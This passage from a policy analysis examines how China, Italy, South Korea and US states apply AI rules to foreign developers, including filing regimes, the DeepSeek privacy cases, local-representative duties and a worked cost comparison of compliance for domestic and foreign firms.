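Chinese regulators removed more than 14,000 AI websites, apps and agents in the first phase of a campaign that began in April 2026, whereas the European Commission has yet to order a model off the market. The violations the Chinese regulators were looking for included failure to register models, along with poor content filtering and missing labels, according to *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign* in the Global Times, a state newspaper.

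The duty to register comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other bodies in July 2023, and they took effect that August.

### Services to the mainland public

Article 2 applies the Measures to the use of generative AI "to provide services to the public in the [mainland] PRC", according to the translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). This test doesn't depend on where a company has its head office or trained its model. Larch, the hypothetical Canadian developer, would come under the Measures if it sold subscriptions in Shanghai, but not if it sold them only in Brazil.

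The same article excludes companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A laboratory in Hangzhou can therefore train a model of any size, and let its own staff use it, without having any duties under the Measures. SB 53 is stricter on this point because it also covers internal use.

A company that serves the public also has duties covering how its model was trained. It must use data and underlying models from lawful sources, respect copyright, obtain consent for personal information where the law requires it, and take steps to make its training data more accurate. It must also explain this data to inspectors who ask. The service must uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and must not produce content that, for example, incites subversion or harms the nation's image. If the service produces illegal content, the company must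 stop it, correct the model and report the matter.

Article 17 also requires services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to undergo a security assessment and make a filing. The April 2023 draft would have required an assessment of every public service (Library of Congress, 2023), but regulators relaxed the rules after public comments, before they took effect. The law firm Han Kun (2023) found the final version more tolerant of immature services and more concerned with encouraging innovation.

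In practice, companies wait until the regulator has accepted their filing before they open a service to everyone, so the filing works much like a licence. Article 17 doesn't expressly require them to wait for approval, and the older algorithm rules it refers to let companies file up to ten working days after launch.

### Alibaba's launch and Apple's

Alibaba unveiled its Qwen model in April 2023 and at first let only invited business customers try it. It opened the chatbot to the public that September, soon after completing its filing. ITHome's *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026) lists the filing number, which begins with the name of Alibaba's home province, Zhejiang, and ends in 20230901, presumably a date.

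A Chinese company that files today has more detailed instructions. It applies through its local internet regulator and submits the results of its own security assessment. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, a March 2024 technical document, TC260-003, set the standard for that assessment. Under that document, a company had to write at least 2,000 test questions. Its model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions in a set it should not answer, and no more than 5% of those in a set it should. Because of the limit on refusals, a company could not pass with a chatbot that avoided politics by refusing to discuss China at all. A national standard on the same subject, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), took effect in November 2025.

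Apple took much longer. In October 2024, when Apple Intelligence reached American iPhones, its chief executive, Tim Cook, said there was "a very specific regulatory process" to complete in China. UDN's *AI手機將登陸？* (2025) reports that Apple then set up a company in Shanghai whose business includes processing and storing data, and that analysts linked this to China's demand that data stay in the country. Apple also needed a Chinese partner, and chose Alibaba after reported talks with Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent.

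The Shanghai company completed the filing for iPhones on July 8, 2026, as Global Times' *Apple Intelligence completes registration for mobile generative AI services in China* reports. Apple then had to update the phones' own permits, which required the industry ministry to clear Alibaba's models, according to Engadget's *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China*. A trial for software developers began on November 4, and registration for tablets and laptops followed within days. Apple planned to open the service to the public in December, 26 months after its American launch, compared with a wait of about five months in Europe.

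In Hürriyet Daily News' *Apple AI tools come to China after two-year delay* (2026), Zhang Yi, founder of the research firm iiMedia, blamed "compliance costs" for the late launch. Those costs are probably only part of the explanation, because Apple also rebuilt the product on different underlying models during those two years, according to The Straits Times' *Apple gets long-awaited approval for Alibaba-powered iPhone AI tools in China*. The same article says the wait gave Chinese phone makers a head start, so in this case the country's AI rules held back a foreign company more than its domestic rivals.

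Apple has also trained a language model specifically for China with Alibaba's support, according to a Reuters report cited in *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026). No developer appears to have done this for Europe. China's content rules give companies good reason to make a separate version, because few customers elsewhere want a chatbot that follows the Chinese government's positions. China's market is large enough to change what Apple sells there, but these rules are unlikely to spread to other countries through Apple's products.

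### Filing, registration and hosting

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) shows that 1,245 services had completed the national filing by October 31, 2026. The total was 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Companies completed more filings in the first ten months of 2026 than in all of 2025. The total isn't a count of models or of companies, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

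Another 955 applications had completed a simpler local registration, which is for products that directly use a model someone else has filed. For example, a travel app that answers questions through Qwen would normally register. The app must also show users the model's name and its filing or registration number.

A company that runs an unfiled open-weight model on its own servers and offers it to the mainland public under its own name should normally file, according to Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, a guide for businesses. A company that substantially retrains a filed model may also have to file, though the regulator has published no measure of what counts as substantial. A tool open only to a company's employees generally needs neither procedure.

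China therefore places duties on hosts of open-weight models, whom SB 53 does not cover. Chinese app stores help enforce these rules. Huawei's store now checks whether AI services are registered, so it can reject an unregistered app before an official sees it.

### Rules added in 2025 and 2026

Since September 2025, labelling rules have required companies to put a visible notice on AI-generated content and a hidden marker in the file's metadata, as Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* describes. Another regulation issued that month requires most network operators to report larger cybersecurity incidents to the provincial regulator within four hours. New York and Illinois give frontier developers 72 hours to report most critical incidents.

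In October 2025 China's legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article supports AI development and calls for ethical rules and for monitoring and assessment of risks. Rules on services that imitate human interaction, such as companion chatbots, took effect in July 2026. That month the national planning agency said it would speed up work on a general AI law, according to a July 2026 newsletter from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree.

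In August 2025 the industry ministry published draft rules on ethics reviews, which listed research activities that would need a second review by outside experts. The list included work on highly autonomous decision-making systems and on systems that can steer public opinion. As drafted, the research itself would have triggered the review, so a laboratory could have needed one for a system it never meant to release.

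### Blocking and the companies' own restrictions

Under Article 20, if a service from abroad breaks the rules, the Cyberspace Administration can notify other authorities to take "technical measures" against it. State-owned carriers run the gateways that connect China's internet to the rest of the world, and filters there can make a foreign website unreachable for most people in China. The regulator can therefore act against a company like OpenAI without taking it to a Chinese court or collecting a fine, both of which California would need to do to punish a foreign developer under SB 53.

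Control of the network thus solves much of the problem of enforcing a market-access rule. But some people get around the filters with virtual private networks (VPNs), which route their traffic through another country, and a filter can't remove a model that somebody has already downloaded. To get this control, a government would need to build an internet censorship system, or something close to one, and few democracies would accept that for the sake of AI safety.

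The American companies also keep Chinese users out. Hürriyet Daily News reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have barred them or restricted their access, and are unlikely to get Chinese clearance. Someone in Shanghai who reaches OpenAI's website through a VPN may still fail the company's checks on location, phone number or payment. Because China's rules and the companies' restrictions operate at the same time, the companies' absence is not evidence that the filing rules drove them away, and some would stay out even if China abolished those rules.

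The Measures apply to domestic and foreign services alike, but foreign companies have more to arrange. Article 23 subjects them to China's restrictions on foreign investment. Sabio (2026), in *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*, warns that a company may find too late that its overseas model or corporate structure can't support a filing. His firm offers services to companies entering China, so he has reason to stress the difficulty, though Apple's experience supports his warning. Foreign companies can succeed, as Apple and Samsung did in July 2026. But a rule that gives everyone the same duties on paper can still protect local companies, so defenders of market-access rules can't simply cite China as an example of equal treatment.

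### Versions for other countries

The Measures bind the Chinese developers that American politicians worry about. Alibaba must assess Qwen before offering it to the mainland public, so the claim that China puts no guardrails on its companies is too broad.

Article 2 of the Measures covers only services to the mainland public. If Alibaba offered a version of Qwen only to Brazilians, the Measures would not seem to require a filing for it. Other Chinese laws would still apply to Alibaba, and officials in Beijing could press the company without relying on the Measures.

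The rules are harder to apply to open weights. A file of parameters produces no text until somebody runs it, so a developer could argue that publishing one isn't a service "for the generation of text". On that view, the duties begin when a host in China offers the model to the public, and a host in São Paulo has none. Some effects of the Chinese rules remain wherever the model is used, because material the developer removed from the training data is missing from every copy. Other effects are easy to undo. In 2025 Perplexity, an American search company, retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions on subjects censored in China.

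### Whether the rules have slowed Chinese developers

Ten leading Chinese companies released 16 new models in September 2026, according to a count by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, reported in UDN's *不聽美企喊放慢？* (2026). The ranking site BenchLM counted two new language models from eight Chinese companies in the first quarter, 17 in the second and 20 in the third. American companies released 59 over the same nine months. Alibaba's latest flagship has about 2.4 trillion parameters, and in September the company announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion.

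The number of generative AI users in China had grown to more than 700 million by mid-2026, according to a government report covered in Lianhe Zaobao's *中国生成式AI用户突破7亿人 普及率超过五成* (2026). The report also found that Chinese teams had made the top six models on a global ranking by usage. Low prices probably account for much of that usage. UDN cites estimates that Anthropic's most advanced model costs 20 to 50 times as much as new DeepSeek and Xiaomi models for the same task.

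These figures make a severe slowdown unlikely, but they can't show how fast Chinese developers would have moved without the rules. Model counts are an especially weak measure, because a company may be able to publish weights without filing. American models still perform better, but the shortage of advanced chips under US export controls is a more likely reason than the Measures, which let a company keep training while it waits for permission to serve the public. The clearest drawback of the rules is a later public launch. Qwen opened to everyone five months after it was unveiled, though some of that time would have gone on ordinary testing.

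Another reason for caution in using China as proof that safety rules impose little burden is that its rules mainly govern content. CSET notes in the introduction to its translation of the 2024 document that the text names more than 30 risks. Some, such as bias and leaks of personal information, are familiar elsewhere, while others concern how a model discusses China's history and political system. Whether a service must file depends on its possible influence on public opinion, so a modest chatbot can need an assessment when a far more capable model used only inside a laboratory does not.

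China's guidance on AI incidents also emphasizes control of content. Under a standards committee's guide from September 2025, providers should report immediately if, for example, a service seriously violates socialist core values five times within 24 hours. Incident reports under California's SB 53, by contrast, concern catastrophic risk and physical harm.

The Chinese documents do mention catastrophic risk. The introduction to TC260-003 tells providers to be careful with AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to watch for its use in making biological or chemical weapons. The numerical pass marks, however, are for content. Chelsey Tam, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, thinks Beijing has a clear motive to do more on safety, because it wants AI to develop without endangering social and political stability. If the planned AI law required tests for weapons risks or loss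 of control before a public launch, Chinese developers would face a burden much closer to the one American companies complain about.

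## DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

In early 2025, Italy and South Korea each tried to apply local law to DeepSeek. The cases concerned privacy and consumer protection rather than AI safety, but they are still useful evidence about enforcement because DeepSeek has no offices outside China.

### Italy's privacy order

On January 28, 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the two companies behind DeepSeek what personal data they collected, from which sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis. It also asked whether they stored the data on servers in China. In its press release, *IA*, the Garante warned of a possible risk to the data of millions of people in Italy.

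DeepSeek answered the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, had no plans to, and had removed its app from the Italian app stores. According to the order that followed, the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), DeepSeek also claimed that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) did not apply to it.

The GDPR covers companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in it, even for free. When the Garante checked on January 30, the app was no longer in Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but the website still worked and registered users could log in. The Garante concluded that DeepSeek was clearly offering its service to people in Italy. DeepSeek's position was weak anyway, because the GDPR applies across the EU and Silicon UK's *Italy Blocks DeepSeek Over Data Concerns* reported that the app was still available in other member countries.

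The Garante found several breaches. DeepSeek's privacy policy was only in English, the company stored data in China without the required safeguards, and it had not appointed a representative in the EU. The authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately or face fines and criminal penalties. Because a chatbot can't answer a question without processing it, the order effectively banned DeepSeek from serving people in Italy.

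The Garante's press release announcing the order, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), said that the authority "blocks DeepSeek", but DeepSeek only partly complied. Longo's *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* reports that people who had already installed the app could keep using it and that the website stayed open. The Garante notified an association of internet providers of the violation, but it had no legal power to make them block the site. Since the app could no longer be downloaded even before the order, and the website stayed open after it, it is hard to identify anything the order itself stopped.

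### Italy's consumer case

Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, which also enforces consumer law, got further with a case it opened in April 2025 about hallucinations, the false or invented statements that chatbots sometimes produce. DeepSeek had a standing warning to users, in English, that answers were "for reference only".

DeepSeek had told the Garante that it wasn't in the Italian market, but it cooperated with the AGCM. It asked to see the case file, attended a hearing in September and proposed a set of commitments. The AGCM (2025) made these binding in December and closed the case without finding an infringement. DeepSeek promised to:

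- show permanent warnings in Italian below the chat box and on the sign-up page, and add one to answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance
- translate its terms of use into Italian and show them to visitors with Italian internet addresses
- reduce hallucinations, partly by filtering its training data more carefully

Breaking the commitments could cost DeepSeek between €10,000 and €10 million. The warnings were in place by April 2026, according to the AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026).

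The AGCM noted that the Italian terms would be the first national version of DeepSeek's site. DeepSeek can limit those terms and the warnings to Italy, but it can't easily limit the effects of better training data, so an Italian consumer case could slightly improve the model used in other countries. However, DeepSeek had its own reasons to want fewer errors, and the AGCM's decision describes no numerical target for reducing them.

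DeepSeek's two responses probably differed in large part because the AGCM's demands were easier to meet than the Garante's. The AGCM wanted warnings and a translation, whereas the Garante wanted the service to stop.

### South Korea's suspension

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission sent DeepSeek its own questions on January 31, 2025. DeepSeek appointed a local agent on February 10 and admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law when it launched. The commission recommended that DeepSeek suspend the app while it fixed the problems, and the company stopped new downloads on February 15, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek App New Downloads Suspended* (2025). As in Italy, the website and installed copies of the app kept working, and the commission could only advise people not to type personal information into them.

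Nam Seok, who led the investigation, stressed that the South Korean suspension was voluntary. Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information* quotes him contrasting it with Italy, where he said the authorities had suspended the service. But the Garante's order shows that DeepSeek itself withdrew the app in Italy. The two countries differed more in what happened next.

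The commission reported in April that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to four companies in China and the United States without telling the users or getting their consent. One of the companies, Volcano, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had received the full text of users' prompts. DeepSeek also gave users no way to keep their prompts out of its training data, and it did not check whether users were under 14.

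DeepSeek fixed some of these problems before the findings came out. It began letting users opt out of training on March 17, added age checks, and stopped sending prompts to Volcano on April 10, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data* dates the end of those transfers a month earlier.

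The commission then recommended further corrections, including deletion of the prompts that Volcano already held. Such recommendations gain the force of an order if the company accepts them within ten days, and it must then report on its progress within 60 days. The app returned to Korean stores on April 28, a little over ten weeks after it left, with a privacy policy in Korean and a section on Korean law. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that the commission had not been able to confirm the deletion at that point. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the case as concluded in November 2025.

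The Korean commission got more from DeepSeek with a recommendation than the Garante did with an order. This may be because the recommendation gave the company a list of repairs and a way back into the app stores, which the order did not. DeepSeek may also have cared more about Korean users, and two cases are too few to separate these explanations. They also don't show how DeepSeek would respond to a costly safety duty. A company that will translate its privacy policy, which is cheap, might still leave a market rather than pay for months of testing.

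### Levers over a company with no local assets

If a foreign company refuses to pay a fine and has no local property, a court has nothing to seize. The regulator then has to act through other companies that it depends on, or require it to appoint a local representative.

| Lever | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| App stores | New downloads | The website and installed apps |
| Payment companies | Subscriptions and other paid access | Free use |
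| Cloud hosts | A service running on computers in the country | A service running on computers abroad |
| Corporate and government customers | Use at work and in those customers' own products | Use by everyone else |
| Mandatory local representative | Nothing directly, but officials have somebody to question and serve with papers | The whole service, if the company ignores them |
| Network blocking | Ordinary access to the website and app | Access through VPNs, and downloaded models |

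App stores are the obvious place to start enforcement, because Apple and Google have staff and money in most countries and would risk too much by ignoring regulators there. But neither the Italian nor the Korean case tested whether a privacy authority could make them remove an app, because DeepSeek removed its app itself.

Cutting off payments would have achieved little in Italy because DeepSeek's consumer services there are free. The threat would matter far more to a developer that depends on subscription revenue, though such a developer already has more reason to comply.

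Whether a regulator can shut down a service through its cloud provider depends on where the computers are. If Larch, the hypothetical Canadian developer, served Koreans from a data centre in Seoul, an order to the data centre's operator would take the service down. An order to Volcano in Beijing would be about as hard to enforce as one to DeepSeek itself.

Customers are easier to control, especially when the government is one of them. In early 2025 Taiwan barred its ministries from using DeepSeek's service and Australia banned it from government devices, according to Benzinga. A regulator could also forbid banks to use a model whose developer had not met local safety duties. The developer would then lose some of its most valuable customers, without affecting anyone who uses the chatbot at home.

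The Garante wanted the power to block illegal services at the network level, which it lacked, and told Longo that it could not enforce its decisions without it. Italian law already makes internet providers block illegal betting sites and pirated football streams, so extending this to chatbots would not require filters on the scale of China's, but it would give officials the power to cut off a source of information.

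### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act has its own rule on local representatives. The country enacted the law on January 21, 2025, ten days before the privacy commission first wrote to DeepSeek, according to CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). It took effect on January 22, 2026. Under Article 4, the law covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea, as the lawyer 이 (2026) explains in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*. A foreign company can therefore come under the law without a Korean office or server. This test is potentially wider than the EU's, because a model could affect Koreans before anyone had placed it on the Korean market.

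The act combines general duties, such as telling users they are dealing with generative AI, with safety duties for the largest systems. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) puts the threshold for the safety duties at 10^26 operations, the same as California's SB 53. Companies whose systems exceed it may have to manage risks throughout a system's life and report the results to the science ministry.

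The representative rule covers many more companies. A foreign AI company without an address or office in Korea must appoint a representative if it meets any one of these conditions:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least a million Korean users a day over the last three months of the previous year
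- an earlier fine for disobeying an order from the ministry to stop or correct a violation

DeepSeek could easily meet the second condition. In early 2025 it reported a theoretical income of about $205 million a year, some 30 times the threshold, so it would qualify even if it earned only a twentieth of the reported amount.

A representative has three tasks. It submits the reports on safety measures for the largest systems, asks the ministry whether a system counts as "high-impact" (used in areas such as health care or hiring), and helps the company meet the duties for high-impact systems. If the representative breaks the law while performing these tasks, the violation counts as the foreign company's own. A representative for DeepSeek might have little to do, since the company's V3 model fell far below the computing threshold.

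The rule burdens only foreign companies, which is the handicap objection in reverse. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, recommends dropping the revenue and user thresholds so that a foreign company would not face stricter oversight because of its size alone. The burden is small, though, because Korean companies are already within reach of the courts, and having a representative mostly puts their foreign rivals in the same position.

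As of August 7, 2026, only Anthropic had complied by appointing a representative and reporting it to the ministry, according to ZDNet Korea's *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐* (2026). Google had applied and was correcting its paperwork, and OpenAI had not finished. The ministry planned to meet the main foreign companies before the end of the year to find out why they were delayed.

The penalty is one reason for the delay. The fine for failing to appoint a representative is 20 million won, or about $13,000, however often the company offends. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises American exporters that the ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least the first year, except after serious harm such as a death. An official told Son, a reporter for the Korean news site DigitalToday, that only the punishment was deferred and the duties already applied.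 The official thought companies worried less about the fine than about how compliance would affect their contracts and their position under international law. Some may also be waiting for lawmakers to settle a bill that would require foreign companies with a Korean subsidiary to choose it as their representative.

South Korea has gone further with video games. Amendments passed in October 2026 will let the culture minister make internet companies stop carrying a foreign company's game if the company ignores an order about its local representative, according to Yulchon's *Korea Tightens Video Game Local Representative Regulations And Enforcement* (2026). Once this power takes effect in April 2027, a foreign games company that ignores such an order will risk more than OpenAI now does by missing its filing.

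### Local hosts of open-weight models

None of these measures removes DeepSeek's models from a country, because the company publishes the weights. Even if DeepSeek closed its website to Italians, a company in Milan could still host the model and sell a chatbot under its own name. The Garante's order would not cover that company, because the order is addressed to the two DeepSeek companies and concerns their own service.

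This is hardly a gap in privacy law. The Milan company would control its users' prompts, so it would have the duties under the GDPR, and the Garante could fine it. If it kept the prompts in Milan, the complaint about storage in China would no longer apply. The chair of South Korea's privacy commission seems to have seen it this way. In March 2025, while DeepSeek's app was suspended, the chair called companies' use of open-source models "something to be encouraged", provided that agencies watched for security problems (Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek intends to comply with domestic laws*).

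Consumer law can work similarly. NOVA AI, an app from a Turkish company, gives users access to several other companies' chatbots. The AGCM investigated the Turkish company over its own warnings about hallucinations, and the company had to make its own commitments. The principle that whoever deals with consumers must inform them would also suit a company hosting downloaded weights, although NOVA AI passes questions on to other services instead.

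A developer's safety duties are harder to hand over, because the host did not make the model:

| Duty | Could the Milan host perform it? |
|---|---|
| Warn users and label the model's output | Yes |
| Test the model for dangerous abilities | Yes, with enough money and expertise, but only after the weights are public |
| Report safety incidents | Only those it can see on its own service |
| Describe the training data | Only as far as the developer has published the details |
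| Protect the weights from theft | There is nothing left to protect |
| Shut the model down | Only its own copy |

If a law places its safety duties only on the developer, as SB 53 does, no one the courts can reach has those duties once the developer has left. South Korea's act may do better because it covers businesses that build services on other people's AI as well as AI developers. A host in Seoul would therefore have to tell its users that they were dealing with AI. Cooley describes the safety duties for the largest systems as falling on their "operators", which might include the host. Article 4 could even cover the absent developer, on the argument that publishing the weights in Hangzhou affected users in Korea, but the ministry would again be fining a company with no Korean assets.

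A government could instead forbid anyone to host a model commercially unless its developer had met the safety duties. A developer that wanted its models used abroad would then have a reason to comply. If the developer didn't care, the rule would only ban the model from the local market, and people could still run it privately. South Korea's privacy commission used an illegal transfer of data to China as grounds for having an AI model deleted, in a case involving the payment company Kakao Pay, according to IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*. But such an order can work when one company holds the model, not when thousands of people have copies.

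The host is the best company to hold responsible, if only because a court can reach it. But testing a frontier model properly could cost more than a ten-person company in Milan can afford, and if 50 hosts offered the same model, each would have to repeat the same tests. A sensible law would let them share one evaluation and require each to monitor its own users and cut off anyone using the model to cause serious harm.

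## Does regulating by market answer the claim?

The cases differ in what brings a duty into force, which connection with the jurisdiction counts, and what officials can do to a company that ignores them:

| Case | Trigger | Territorial link | Means of enforcement | What outside producers did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's car standards | First sale or registration of a new car | Sale or registration in California or a state that copied it | No sale or registration without a certificate | Mostly complied; Volkswagen cheated on the tests |
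| Proposition 12 | Sale of pork | Sale in California | Ban on selling the meat | Two farming groups sued and lost |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Start of training; release or internal use | None in the text | Penalties and injunctions | Never had to comply |
| SB 53 | Qualifying as a large developer; releasing a model; discovering an incident | None in the text | Penalties up to $1 million per violation | No publicly known foreign filings |
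| New York and Illinois frontier laws | Similar to SB 53, plus registration | New York: model developed, deployed or operating there; Illinois: stated only for registration | Penalties up to $3 million per violation; public register | Laws take effect in January 2027 |
| H.R. 9925 (proposed) | Training or releasing a frontier model | Interstate or foreign commerce | Daily penalties and emergency orders | Not yet law |
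| EU AI Act, duties on models | First offer of a model on the EU market | The same offer | Fines up to 3% of turnover; recalls; local representative | Most large American developers signed the code of practice; no Chinese company was on the August 2025 list |
| China's generative AI rules | Offering a service to the mainland public | The same offer | Filing, app stores, network blocking | Apple complied after a long wait; OpenAI, Google and Anthropic stayed out |
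| Italy's privacy order | Processing personal data | Offering a service to people in Italy | Fines, but no power to block | DeepSeek withdrew its app and left its website open |
| South Korea's privacy case | Processing personal data | Serving Korean users | Recommendations that could become orders | DeepSeek suspended downloads, made changes and returned |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act (representative rule) | Passing a size threshold | Effect on the Korean market or users | Fine of about $13,000 | Only Anthropic had complied by August 2026 |

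Outside producers complied most readily when officials controlled access to a market the producers wanted. Carmakers, for example, needed a certificate, and Apple needed a filing. Producers also complied when demands were easy to meet, as DeepSeek's return to the Korean app stores shows. But no regulator has yet enforced a frontier safety duty against a foreign developer, unless the European Commission's questions to some Chinese companies count as enforcement. How such a developer would respond to a burdensome duty is still a guess.

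All these AI laws burden domestic developers, which is the first premise of the handicap objection. The conclusion follows only if the same rule also spares foreign sellers and costs enough to matter. A costly rule that binds every seller doesn't favour foreign ones in that market, and a rule that spares foreign sellers does little harm if it costs almost nothing.

### One duty, two developers

Suppose a jurisdiction requires every developer that offers a model there to run tests and hire auditors, which costs each one $20 million a year regardless of how many customers it has. A domestic developer has revenue of $10 billion, half of it from the regulated market. A foreign rival has revenue of $2 billion, $40 million (2%) of it from that market. Both have a profit margin of 30%.

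Complying would cost each company $20 million a year. The foreign company's annual profit in the regulated market is $12 million, so it would lose $8 million a year by complying, and it leaves. The domestic company's profit there is $1.5 billion, so it stays and pays the cost, which is 0.2% of its revenue.

Leaving costs the foreign company $12 million, or 0.6% of its revenue, three times the domestic company's share. If all its former customers moved to the domestic company, they would bring in another $12 million of profit and cover more than half the cost of the duty. The second premise is therefore false inside the regulated market but true in the rest of the world, where the foreign company now has no duty and the domestic company still has to pay for its tests. But the $20 million cost doesn't rise with sales in Brazil, so it gives the domestic company no reason to charge Brazilians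 more.

The foreign company's decision depends heavily on the 30% margin. A company that leaves a market saves only the cost of serving it, because it still has to train the model for its other customers. If that cost were 40% of local revenue, the foreign company would lose $24 million by leaving, so it would stay. At a 30% margin, it would stay only if its local revenue exceeded about $67 million.

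A company that the courts can't easily reach can also ignore the rule. New York's original act set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, but the amended act cut both to a tenth of that, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. If the foreign company expected one penalty a year, it would do better to pay the new maximum each time than to comply or leave. Under the original maximums, paying would have been the better choice only for the first violation.

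The cost of a duty that delays releases depends instead on what the new model would have earned. Suppose each developer releases one major model a year, and a three-month delay costs it a tenth of its revenue for those three months. If the delay applies only in the regulated market, the foreign company loses $1 million of revenue there, or $300,000 of profit, and stays in that market. The domestic company loses $37.5 million of profit, though this estimate is probably too high, since its competitors in the market are equally late and customers have no newer model to switch to. The domestic company can also launch in Brazil on the same day as its rival.

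The delay does more harm if a company that serves the regulated market has to hold its model back everywhere. The foreign company would then lose $15 million of profit by waiting but only $12 million by leaving that market, so it leaves and gets a three-month head start in every other country. The domestic company would lose more by leaving than by waiting, so it waits and loses $75 million.

Some duties apply in only one market. Suppose the rule requires companies to check the ages of local customers, but not of customers in other markets such as Brazil, at a cost of 0.4% of local revenue. The domestic company again pays $20 million, but the foreign one pays $160,000 and stays in the market.

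| Duty | Foreign developer | Domestic developer | Effect in other markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million a year | Leaves; loses $12 million | Stays; pays $20 million | Small handicap |
| Three-month delay, regulated market only | Stays; loses $0.3 million | Stays; loses $37.5 million | None |
| Three-month delay everywhere | Leaves; loses $12 million | Stays; loses $75 million | Foreign head start of three months |
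| 0.4% of local revenue | Stays; pays $0.16 million | Stays; pays $20 million | None |

Of these duties, only the worldwide delay gives the foreign company much of an advantage. SB 1047 came closest to it, because it required developers to assess a model before releasing it anywhere, but the bill set no waiting period. The EU's duties on models work more like the delay in one market, because a company can release a model elsewhere first.

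### Relocation and customers at home

Regulating by market access almost completely answers the relocation version of the objection. If the domestic company in the example gave up its home market, it would save $20 million a year but lose 75 times as much in profit. If it moved its offices but kept its home customers, it would save nothing. A developer might still gain something by moving the staff who use an unreleased model, because a state has little power over internal use outside its borders.

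Skilled people don't seem to be leaving for China either. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites research finding that of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth of what American ones do, and a shortage of computing power limits what researchers there can try. A requirement to write safety reports is unlikely to outweigh that difference in pay, though we can't tell from these figures how people would react to much stricter American rules.

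The home-market version is harder to dismiss, because American companies already use Chinese models. According to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase run them on local servers. Polsia, a start-up in San Francisco, cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a model from MiniMax, a company in Shanghai. Polsia's founder said he would use Anthropic if cost were no problem.

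These companies seem to be responding to price rather than regulation. El Financiero describes a test in which seven models built the same website for an imaginary coffee shop. Most of the sites worked fully, but Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $48.99 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max cost $4.08. If Anthropic passed on a duty worth 0.2% of its revenue, its price would rise by about ten cents. OpenAI's cheaper model cost $4.35, so an American company can compete for this work on price.

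Regulating by market removes the advantage that worries opponents when a Chinese company serves Americans from its own machines, provided the model is above the computing threshold and the state can enforce the rule. It mostly doesn't remove that advantage when American customers run a downloaded copy. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's act doesn't cover companies that only use or host somebody else's model. DoorDash therefore has no duties under the act for the Chinese model it uses, and the model's developer may be able to ignore the act. For open weights, the second premise is close to true even in the home market.

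A government could close part of that gap by putting legal duties on commercial hosts. Semafor's opinion column *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* argues that trying to enforce a ban on Chinese open-weight models would be futile. That is probably true for people who run a model at home, but the argument is less convincing for a listed company like DoorDash, which has lawyers and auditors and is easy for regulators to find.

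### Third markets and the rival state

Like SB 1047, a rule based on market access puts no duties on a Chinese developer that sells in Jakarta but has no American customers. A defender of the rule therefore has to show that the duty costs too little to matter or doesn't apply outside the United States.

Price differences between models are much larger than the duty in the example. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, compared DeepSeek's V4 with a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 mini, on seven benchmarks. The Chinese model was cheaper on five, and its cost ranged from 53% below the American model's to 41% above it. An extra 0.2% would rarely decide which of the two an Indonesian company bought, but a model arriving three months later might affect the choice.

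Regulating by market does almost nothing to answer the rival-state version of the claim, because a state can develop AI for its military without selling it in the regulated market. It could make matters slightly worse if foreign developers left the market to avoid a duty that domestic developers still had. A defender of the rule has to turn to the third premise and show that the rule causes little delay compared with the lead.

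### Estimates of compliance costs

No developer appears to have published what it spends to comply with a frontier AI law. Most estimates come from people who had already taken a side.

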